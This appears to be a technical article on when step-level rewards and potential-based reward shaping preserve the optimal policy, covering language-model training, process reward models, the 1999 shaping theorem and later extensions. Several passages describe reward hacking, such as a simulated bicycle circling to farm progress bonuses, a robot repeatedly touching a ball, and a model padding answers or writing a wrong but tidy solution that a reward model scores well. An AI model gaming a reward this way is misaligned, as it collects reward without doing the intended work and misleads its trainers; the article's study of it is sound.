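# When step-level rewards preserve or change the outcome-optimal policy

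## Outcome rewards, step rewards and the optimal policy

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to train language models that write out reasoning steps before giving an answer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer, so the simplest scheme is an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is easy to compute and fairly hard to game, but it arrives only once, at the end of a text that may run to thousands of words, and it doesn't show which parts of the text helped.

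A step reward is a reward for one step of the reasoning, which the trainer adds to the outcome reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), step rewards provide dense feedback, which helps with long chains of reasoning, but labels for individual steps are expensive. Step rewards also encourage reward hacking, in which the model learns to collect the reward without doing the work the designers intended. Adding step rewards changes the quantity that training maximises, and mathematics can partly settle whether this also changes the optimal behaviour. Sometimes the same behaviour remains optimal, but training can also come to favour something else, such as a solution padded with needless steps.

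### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Researchers describe this as a Markov decision process to apply reinforcement learning theory to it. Such a process has states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

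Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, translate reinforcement learning terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, so Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define the transition function as concatenation. When the model picks an end-of-sequence token, the episode ends and no further reward can follow.

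This decision process is unusually simple. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, whereas a robot that turns its wheels may slip and end up in different places. All the randomness therefore comes from the model's own choices. The Markov condition holds automatically because the state contains the entire history. Two partial responses that differ in even one token remain different states however they continue, so the partial responses to a prompt form a tree.

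A model could in principle keep writing forever. *Hista and Numca* (2026) therefore treats a state as terminal when the end-of-sequence token appears or when the text reaches a maximum length, and Han and Hu rely on the same cap to ensure that generation ends. With step rewards, the cap can also affect whether a best policy exists. If every step earned a fixed positive bonus and length were unlimited, there might be no best policy, because a longer response would always score higher.

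An action can be defined at different sizes. *CPGD* (2025) contrasts the token-level process with a response-level one, in which the whole response is a single action and the episode ends after one move. Work on step rewards mostly uses an intermediate size, where an action appends one reasoning step, such as a line of a derivation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a double line break or a special token as typical markers of where a step ends. Since the model writes these markers, it controls how many steps a response has. It can add needless steps, split one step into several, or merge several into one without changing the final answer.

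### Policies, returns and values

A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. For a language model the policy is the model: its weights determine the probability of every possible next token, and multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the response as a whole. The return is the sum of the rewards collected in an episode,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

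where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. For text the usual choice is γ = 1. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, justify this by noting that a discount below 1 serves to keep infinite sums finite, and a text episode always ends. A smaller γ would also bring in a preference that nobody asked for. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer whose reward arrives with the hundredth token is worth about 0.37, and one that takes two hundred tokens about 0.14, so the discount alone would favour brevity.

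The value of a state, V^π(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under the policy π. The action value, Q^π(s, a), is the same expectation with the first action fixed to a. Their difference, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is the advantage of the action, which measures how much better it is than what the policy does on average from that state. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0 and no discount, the value of a half-finished solution is the probability that the policy will finish it correctly. If the policy succeeds from some point 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the time once it has written a certain step, that step has an advantage of 0.3. A step that repeats earlier text and leaves the chance of success unchanged has an advantage of zero.

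An optimal policy maximises the expected return. An outcome-optimal policy maximises the expected outcome reward alone, which for a reward of 1 or 0 means maximising the probability of a correct answer. There are usually very many such policies, because the outcome reward does not depend on how a correct response reaches its answer.

### Outcome rewards, step rewards and process reward models

Write R(y) for the outcome reward of a complete response y. If y has K steps and step k earns b_k, the total step reward is

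B(y) = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K

and a trainer who uses both maximises the expected value of R(y) + B(y).

The step rewards often come from a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores the individual steps of a solution. Lambert explains that annotators usually mark each step of many sample solutions as correct, neutral or incorrect (or just correct or not), and the PRM learns to predict the mark from the prompt, the step and the steps before it. It typically outputs the probability that the step is correct. Lambert adds that the marks need only reflect whether the step itself is right, not whether the solution is on the right path. A true but useless sentence can therefore score well.

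A PRM and a value function both assign numbers to partial solutions, but a PRM usually learns from fixed labels. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come, and its targets shift as the policy improves.

The designer must also choose how to convert a score into a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, takes the logarithm of the PRM's probability. Other methods assign step rewards without a correctness score. To encourage shorter solutions, *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits each response into steps, gives each step a reward that takes efficiency into account, and combines these rewards with an outcome reward based on whether the answer is correct.

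### One prompt and three responses

An example prompt is "Five friends buy tickets at 12 euros each and get 10 euros off the total. What do they pay?" Response A calculates that five tickets cost 60 euros, subtracts 10, and answers 50. Response B does the same, then restates the result in three more steps. Response C applies the discount to every ticket and arrives at 10 euros in six neat steps. Only one of C's steps contains the misreading, and the PRM does not detect it.

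| Response | Steps | PRM scores | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, correct | 0.9, 0.9 | 1 |
| B | A's 2 steps plus 3 restatements, correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 6 tidy steps, wrong | 0.9 for each | 0 |

Suppose the model can give only these three responses. Its expected outcome reward is then 1 minus the probability that it gives C. Every policy that never gives C is outcome-optimal, whether it always gives A, always gives B, or chooses randomly between them.

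Now the trainer turns the scores into step rewards and adds them. Which policies are best can depend on the rule for converting scores into rewards. The responses differ in length, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of an episode. Adding up the scores would put C first. Other rules for converting the same thirteen scores may favour A or B, or leave the two tied.

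 Whether a given rule "preserves the optimum" depends on what one means by the phrase.

### What "preserving the optimum" can mean

The strictest common reading is that the set of optimal policies stays the same. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) splits this into two conditions: every optimal action must remain optimal, and every suboptimal action must remain suboptimal. In the example, A and B must have equal total step rewards, and C's total must be less than theirs plus 1. If B's total is slightly higher than A's, the first condition fails because giving A is no longer optimal. If C's step and outcome rewards together equal those of A and B, the second fails because giving C becomes optimal.

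Under a looser reading, every new optimum need only be correct. The trainer may then break the tie between A and B, as long as C scores below whichever of the two is preferred. Step rewards are often added to break such ties. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a model to search images, notes that a pure outcome reward is the same for grounded, redundant and lucky correct answers. It multiplies the outcome reward by a score for search quality, so a wrong answer gets zero reward regardless of how good the search was.

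In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to the outcome reward instead of multiplying. A correct response receives a base reward of 1 plus a nonnegative bonus for resembling an expert's solution, and a wrong response receives no bonus. They prove that every correct response scores higher than every wrong one, but the proof leaves out a penalty for bad formatting. With the penalty included, the order holds only while the penalty on a correct response is smaller than the base reward. If A received such a bonus and B did not, "always A" would be the only optimal policy. The strict reading counts this as a change because the original set of optimal policies has shrunk, although a user who wants correct answers would be no worse off.

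Under the strictest reading, step rewards must preserve the ranking of all policies by expected reward, including bad ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards that rank all policies the same way always have the same optimal policies, but two rewards with the same optimal policies can rank other policies differently. Three responses are too few to show this difference, because once A and B are tied above C, a policy's rank depends only on how often it gives C. The difference appears if we add a second wrong response, D, and give it a total step reward of 0.5 while the others get none. The optimal policies stay the same, but the order of some other policies changes. For example, a policy that gives A one time in ten and C otherwise has an expected reward of 0.1 with or without the step rewards, while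 always giving D has an expected reward of 0 without them and 0.5 with them.

The two stricter readings become equivalent if the guarantee has to hold for every possible outcome reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a short proof. If the outcome reward is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal. They must all remain optimal after the step reward is added, so the added reward must give every policy the same expected return. Adding the same constant to every policy's expected return cannot change their ranking under any outcome reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based shaping, which adds such a constant, and *HarnessMDP* (2026) writes out the constant for tasks of fixed length. A trainer who cares about only one known outcome reward can also use step rewards that don't meet this condition.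 For example, the bonus for D left the optimum unchanged, but only because D was wrong and the bonus was below 1.

### The optimum and what training reaches

These definitions compare policies as if training could find the best one. In practice, training starts from an existing model, samples a limited number of responses and stops after a limited number of updates. Many training methods also subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from a reference model, which the definition of an outcome-optimal policy leaves out.

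Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, shows the effect of sampling. As Shen and colleagues describe it, GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If all the responses are wrong, every difference is zero and the outcome reward provides no training signal. Zheng and colleagues draw 16 responses per prompt. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of groups that size contain no correct response. The optimum for that prompt is still well defined, but training almost never gets a signal that points towards it. Step rewards can provide one by giving different rewards to different wrong responses.

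Two rewards with identical optima can therefore produce different models. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) notes that this can happen even when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, because shaping often speeds up learning and changes which policies tend to emerge after a fixed number of updates. Conversely, a step reward whose optimum is C does no visible damage in a short run if the model never writes anything like C, and the damage may appear only with longer training.

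Proofs about the optimal policy thus support only a limited claim about any actual model. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, adds a step signal that has the form of potential-based shaping but applies it to whole responses under GRPO's normalisation. The paper therefore calls the invariance theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

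## Early failures of bonus rewards and the theorem of 1999

In the 1990s, long before anyone trained language models this way, researchers worked out when bonuses are safe. They had watched learners in small simulated worlds collect the bonuses and neglect the task. They call the use of guiding bonuses reward shaping, a term from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of a dog that has to fetch slippers. An owner who waits until the dog completes the whole task may never get to reward it, so the owner first rewards the dog for entering the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up. Parr points out that the owner keeps changing the reward as the dog improves, which is much less practical with an algorithm. A bonus in a reward function usually stays there throughout training, and the learner can keep collecting it long after it has served its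 purpose.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to keep a simulated bicycle upright and steer it to a goal. It had to learn both at once, and a learner that keeps falling over will rarely reach a distant goal by chance. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away.

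The bicycle circled near its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function favoured this. If the goal is far away, a lap with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. The reward function gave a bonus for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, so every lap increased the total reward. The learning algorithm worked as intended when it learned to circle.

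Parr describes a similar failure with a robot that was supposed to score goals in soccer. An untrained robot rarely scores by accident, so the designers added a reward for reaching the ball. The robot stayed beside the ball and "vibrated", touching it repeatedly without trying to score. This is weaker evidence than the bicycle case, because Parr gives no figures and the bicycle experimenters reported the fault themselves.

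Making the bonus small enough to fix the problem is hard. If a goal is worth 100 and a touch is worth 1, a hundred touches earn as much as a goal. Cutting the touch bonus to 0.01 raises that number to ten thousand, which a robot with enough time can still reach.

### A loop with numbers

Toryn Klassen's 2016 presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, the move into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. Riding straight from position 1 to the goal takes three moves between positions and the final move, for a return of 97. Each detour of one step forward and one step back lowers the return by 2.

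With a plain progress bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions, a forward move gives a reward of 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so each detour yields a net reward of 1.

The alternative is to give every position a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. Let positions 1 to 4 have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let the goal also have 9. A forward move between these positions still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now loses an extra 3. A detour earns 2 and then loses 4, for a net loss of 2, the same as without any bonus.

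| Route from position 1 | No bonus | Progress bonus | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the progress bonus there is no best route, because one more detour always adds 1. The potential difference adds exactly 9 to the total reward of every route, because the bonuses sum to the potential of the goal minus the potential of the starting position, whatever the bicycle does in between.

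Parr states the general requirement that, in tasks without a discount, the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero. If the learner can get from any state to any other, this requirement alone implies that the bonus is a difference of potentials. The potential of each state can be defined as the total bonus on a path to it from a fixed starting state. Any two paths to the same state must have the same total, because adding the same return path to either one makes a loop with total zero. The bonus for a single move is then the potential at its end minus the potential at its beginning.

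### The theorem and its assumptions

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem that also covers discounted rewards and random transitions. It concerns a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a bounded reward. Here R(s, a, s′) stands for the task's own reward when action a takes the learner from state s to state s′, and the trainer adds a bounded bonus F(s, a, s′). The bonus is potential-based if some function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, satisfies

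F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every transition from a state in which the task is still running. The theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, every optimal policy for R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. This holds for all transition probabilities and all rewards R.
- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, there exist transition probabilities and a reward R for which no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R.

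For γ below 1 no further conditions apply. For γ = 1 the task must have an end state that the learner can never leave and that yields no more reward, and every policy must reach this state with probability 1. A bicycle that can shuttle back and forth forever violates this condition, but a limit on the number of moves restores it. The usual convention sets Φ to zero in the end state. With γ = 1 any Φ can be shifted to fit this convention, because subtracting the same number from every potential leaves their differences unchanged. In the example, subtracting 9 gives the starting position a potential of −9 and the goal a potential of 0. Tasks that can end in several states need more care with these terminal potentials.

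The sufficiency half of the theorem requires Φ to depend only on the state and to stay fixed during training. Φ need not be accurate, and the trainer need not know how the environment works. Ng, Harada and Russell note that multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policy in every task.

According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), in 1975 Porteus established a result similar to the theorem's sufficiency half, under the name "transformation method". The 1999 paper reached this result again and added a partial converse, the necessity half.

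### Proof by telescoping

Suppose a learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its bonuses, discounted and added together, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

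γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that goes on forever with γ below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, because γᵀ shrinks to zero and Φ is bounded on a finite set of states. In an undiscounted task, s_T is the end state and its potential is zero. In both cases, the bonuses along the whole trajectory add up to −Φ(s₀).

The learner's return on any trajectory therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever it does along the way. Averaging over the trajectories that a policy π may produce gives

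V′^π(s₀) = V^π(s₀) − Φ(s₀),

where V′ is the value with the bonus and V the value without it. A policy has no influence over where it starts. If the starting state is random, the shift is the average of −Φ over the possible starting states, and it is still the same for every policy, as Jenner and colleagues point out.

This proves more than the theorem states, because the bonus preserves both the ranking of all policies and the gaps between their returns. A policy that falls 5 short of the best return without the bonus also falls 5 short with it. *Reward Shaping* concludes that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is nearly optimal for the original one, which matters because training rarely reaches an exact optimum.

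With a discount, a loop that returns to state s after n steps collects (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. A learner still gains no advantage by repeating the loop, because this only spreads the same total reward over more steps. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a state has a potential of −10. A learner that stays there forever receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A learner that moves at once to a state with potential 0 receives the whole 10 in one step, and nothing more if it then stays among states with potential 0.

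Bahrpeyma (2026) makes the same distinction in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Individual transitions in a loop may earn positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its total shaped return by looping.

Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the γ in front of Φ(s′) in practice, but without it a learner can gain reward by going in a loop. Suppose a learner moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and then back, again with γ = 0.9. Without the factor, it gains 3 and then loses 3 one step later, which is discounted to 2.7, so the loop gives a net gain of 0.3. With the factor, it gains 2.7 and then loses 2.7 after discounting, so the net gain is zero.

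### Proof by the Bellman equation

Telescoping compares whole policies from the start of a task. The other standard proof compares actions within a single state, which also covers states that a given policy never visits. It uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values of the actions available one step later:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ].

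Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. E averages over the possible next states s′.

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

Φ(s′) can move inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the bonus F. Writing Q′(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) turns the equation into

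Q′(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q′(s′, a′) ].

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus. For γ below 1 it has only one bounded solution, so Q′ = Q* − Φ must be the optimal action value in that task. The bonus shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same argument works without discounting if the end state has potential zero.

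This holds in the row of positions. At position 2, going forward is worth 98 without a bonus. Going back is worth 96, because the bicycle loses 1 by returning to position 1 and then earns 97. With the goal's potential set to 0, position 2 has a potential of −6, so the bonus adds 6 to both values. They become 104 and 102, and going forward is still better by 2.

Replacing the maximum with an average over the actions of a policy π gives the same relation for π: Q′^π = Q^π − Φ and V′^π = V^π − Φ. *Reward Shaping* proves this for tasks of fixed length by working backwards from the last step. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels Φ, so the advantage of every action under every policy is the same with and without the bonus. A potential-based bonus gives the learner reward earlier, but it cannot make a useless action better than the policy's average.

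### The necessity half and its quantifier

Proving the necessity half of the theorem requires showing that every bonus that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in at least one task. Such tasks are easy to construct when rewards are not discounted.

A bonus that depends on the action can change the optimal policy. Suppose actions a and b can both take the learner from s to s′, but a earns a bonus larger by Δ. In one such task, both actions always lead to s′ and the only reward is Δ/2 for taking b. Action b is better without the bonus, but adding the bonus makes a better by Δ/2.

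If the bonus depends only on the states before and after a move, try to build a potential for it. Set Φ(end) = 0 and Φ(s) = −F(s, end), which gives the correct bonus for every move directly into the end state. Since F is not potential-based, this attempt must fail for some other move, from a state s to a state u. There, F(s, u) differs from Φ(u) − Φ(s). Inserting the definition of Φ and rearranging gives

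F(s, u) + F(u, end) ≠ F(s, end).

The route through u and the direct route to the end therefore earn different total bonuses. Let Δ be the total for the route through u minus the total for the direct route. Now choose a task in which the learner at s picks one of the two routes, and let R pay Δ/2 for the direct one and nothing for the other. If Δ is positive, the direct route is best without the bonus and the route through u is best with it. If Δ is negative, the change goes the other way. (If u is s itself, replace the route through u with an action that stays in s or ends the task, with equal probability.)

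For example, suppose the only bonus is 3 for moving from s to u. If the task reward is 1.5 for the direct route and 0 for the route through u, the bonus makes the route through u optimal. If the reward for the direct route is 10 instead, the direct route stays optimal. The bonus also leaves the optimum unchanged in a task where the route through u was already better. The optimum switches only if the direct route was ahead by less than 3, and at exactly 3 the two routes tie.

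For every bonus that is not potential-based, there is some task in which it changes the optimum, but it need not do so in every task, or in the one the trainer cares about. Ng, Harada and Russell write that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take the theorem to mean that all useful shaping signals must be potential-based, a stronger claim than the one Ng, Harada and Russell proved. A trainer can still use another kind of bonus, but has to check whether it changes the optimum in the task at hand.

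*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a simulated soccer team that used such bonuses with a different kind of safeguard. Andre and Teller evolved the team's programs by repeatedly selecting and recombining the best-scoring ones. To reward good play even when nobody scored a goal, they gave credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it. They scaled the parts of the score so that each one outweighed all the less important ones combined. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths, kicking it in hundredths, a goal in whole points and a win in tens.

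Although the kicking score was not a difference of potentials, it was capped low enough that no amount of kicking could make up for a missed goal. Andre and Teller report that the lesser items had no appreciable effect once a team had learned to score. The cap protects the optimum only in the looser sense, since the kicking score can still decide between two teams with equal results. The designer also has to know the maximum total for each item. The team won one match, drew one and lost one at the 1998 RoboCup competition. This shows that the scheme was workable but doesn't isolate the effect of the ordering.

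The original necessity proof covers a trainer who knows nothing about the transitions. Jenner and colleagues observe that trainers usually know something, for instance that a robot on a grid cannot jump to a distant square. They prove that potential-based bonuses are often still the only ones that are safe for every task consistent with such partial knowledge. When the transitions are fully known, other reward changes can also be safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

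### Why the optimal value makes a good potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested approximating the optimal value function V*, where V*(s) is the expected return from state s under optimal play. The relation Q′ = Q* − Φ explains why. If Φ = V*, then

Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for all others. The optimal value of every state in the shaped task is zero, so there is no future reward left for the learner to predict. It can judge an action by its expected immediate reward alone. Parr adds that value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly improves its estimates of all the state values, then finishes after one round if it starts from zero.

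In the row of positions, the optimal values are 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 at the goal. With these values as potentials, a forward move between positions earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a backward move earns −1 − 1 = −2. The final move earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. The learner can therefore tell that going back is a mistake before it reaches the goal.

Anyone who knew V* exactly would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential has to be a guess. Ng, Harada and Russell tested such guesses on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a cost of 1 per step. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They reasoned that a step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, counting the distance in horizontal and vertical steps. A square 10 steps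 from the goal then has a potential of −12.5. They also tried half of this potential, which greatly underestimates the remaining cost.

In a harder version, the learner had to collect four flags in a fixed order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t,

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. This looks like an ordinary bonus for reaching milestones. However, the learner cannot collect the same flag twice, and every run that ends at the goal receives 45 in total, so the bonus gives no reason to prefer one successful route over another. The state has to record which flags the learner already holds, or Φ would not be a function of the state.

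Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. The theorem does not guarantee this, and Parr warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration. On the grid, a potential that increased with distance from the goal would reward the learner's early steps away from the goal, even though the shortest route remained optimal.

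## Extensions from 2003 to 2017 for actions, changing potentials and episodes that end

The 1999 theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state and stay fixed during training. But a trainer's advice may concern actions, a potential learned from experience changes during training, and many tasks can end in more than one state. Later researchers worked out what each case requires, though one proposed extension turned out to be wrong.

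### Potentials that depend on the action

In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials of the form Φ(s, a), which rate an action in a state, so that a trainer can recommend a particular move. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, let the bonus depend on the learner's next action, a′, as well as on the current one:

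F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The bonuses still telescope, but the sum now leaves −Φ(s, a) instead of −Φ(s), so the action values become

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

This shift can differ between two actions in the same state. Suppose action a is worth 10 and action b is worth 8, and the trainer correctly recommends a by giving it a potential of 5 and b a potential of 0. With the bonus, the values become 5 for a and 8 for b, so the advice leads a learner that picks the higher value to choose b. To preserve the optimum, the learner has to pick the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Adding the potential back restores the values to 10 and 8, so the learner chooses a.

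Adding the potential back also makes the advice work early on. While all the learner's estimates are still zero, Φ alone determines which action it chooses, so it follows the recommendation. Potentials over states have a similar effect. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora that, in Q-learning with a table of values, a learner that gets the bonus and starts with estimates of zero makes the same updates as a learner without the bonus whose estimates start at Φ. A fixed potential therefore helps about as much as a good first guess at the values.

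Policy gradient algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so they may have no action values to add Φ to. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) proposes a way to use such advice in these algorithms.

### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that earlier proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes. They allow it to change and define the bonus as

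F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where the learner is in s at time t and arrives in s′ at time t + 1. The learner then leaves s′ with the same version of the potential with which it arrived, and the two terms cancel as before.

This fails if a program uses a single version of the potential for both terms of a step's bonus. Suppose there is no discount and a state's potential rises from 4 to 7 while the learner is there. The program calculates the arrival bonus with the old version and the departure bonus with the new one, so the learner gains 4 and then loses 7. Passing through this state reduces the total reward by 3, while a route through states with unchanged potentials has no such loss.

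With the correct pairing, the bonuses add up to −Φ₀(s₀), whatever caused the potentials to change. According to Bahrpeyma, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds if the task goes on forever. If the task ends, the terminal potential must not depend on the learner's last action.

Many algorithms store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, which raises the problem again. Bahrpeyma warns that recalculating only the arrival term of an old transition destroys the cancellation. Recalculating both terms with the current potential preserves the cancellation, but each revision of the potential then slightly changes the shaped task. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal, and recalculate all stored bonuses this way after each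 update.

### The attempt to turn any reward into a potential

An expert may find it easier to say which actions deserve a reward than to write down a potential. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states. If the expert gives that action a potential of 1 in both states, and the learner takes it in one state, arrives in the other and takes it again, the undiscounted bonus for the first action is 1 − 1 = 0, so the learner gets no encouragement for taking it.

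In 2015 they proposed a method for converting any advice reward, which they call R†. The learner trains a second value function, Φ, on the negated advice −R†, and uses the current estimates as an action potential that changes over time. Once Φ is accurate for the learner's policy, the Bellman equation says that on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the bonus equals the expert's reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the action values shift only by the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a). By their argument, if Φ starts at zero, the learner would not need to add anything back to the action values.

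The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The advice rewarded every move to the right or down. A learner that received this reward directly found a loop and stopped pursuing the goal, much like the bicycle that circled. The learner with the converted advice reached the goal sooner than one without advice.

The claim conflicts with the necessity part of the 1999 theorem. If the bonus equals R† on average, the learner is in effect training on R + R†, which cannot preserve the optimal policy for every R†.

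Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. The initial potential is what remains of the sum only for the first state and action of the run. At a later time t the sum begins with the potential at that time, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

Starting Φ at zero does not help, because Φ moves away from zero as soon as it learns anything.

They confirmed this on a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3, and an expert who gave 1 for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not fix it. A learner next to the goal earns 1 by entering it, but if it steps away and back until time runs out, it collects advice worth 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10. The 2015 experiments had not tested for this failure because their advice pointed towards the goal.

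Adding back the current potential when choosing actions restored the optimum, but even with good advice, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the learner adds back a lower value than the one used to compute its earlier bonuses, which discourages the recommended actions. They proposed instead biasing the choice of actions directly and fading out this bias during training.

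### Episodes that end in different states

In the telescoping proof of 1999, the bonuses of an episode that stops in state s_T add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first of these two terms then vanishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, examined episodes in which it does not. If U is the return without bonuses, the return with them is

U_Φ = U + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

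A policy cannot change Φ(s₀), but it influences which state the episode ends in and how many steps it takes. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) therefore acts as an extra reward that depends on both.

Grześ gives an example with two endings, each one move away from a state with potential 0. The first ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second is better, but the shaped rewards are 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the learner prefers the first for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109. Setting both terminal potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

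In earlier work Grześ had suggested a different repair, which was to pay no bonus for the last move. This fails if the states just before the endings have the same unequal potentials. Add one such state on each route, with potentials of 1000 and 10, and leave out the discount:

| Treatment of the ending | Total for the first ending | Total for the second ending |
|---|---|---|
| No bonuses at all | 0 | 100 |
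| Terminal potentials of 1000 and 10 | 1000 | 110 |
| No bonus for the last move | 1000 | 110 |
| Terminal potentials of zero | 0 | 100 |

With terminal potentials of zero, the last move on the first route has a bonus of 0 − 1000, which cancels everything the learner gained on the way. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the rule is needed because shaping adds a potential on arrival and subtracts it at the next transition, and no transition follows the last state.

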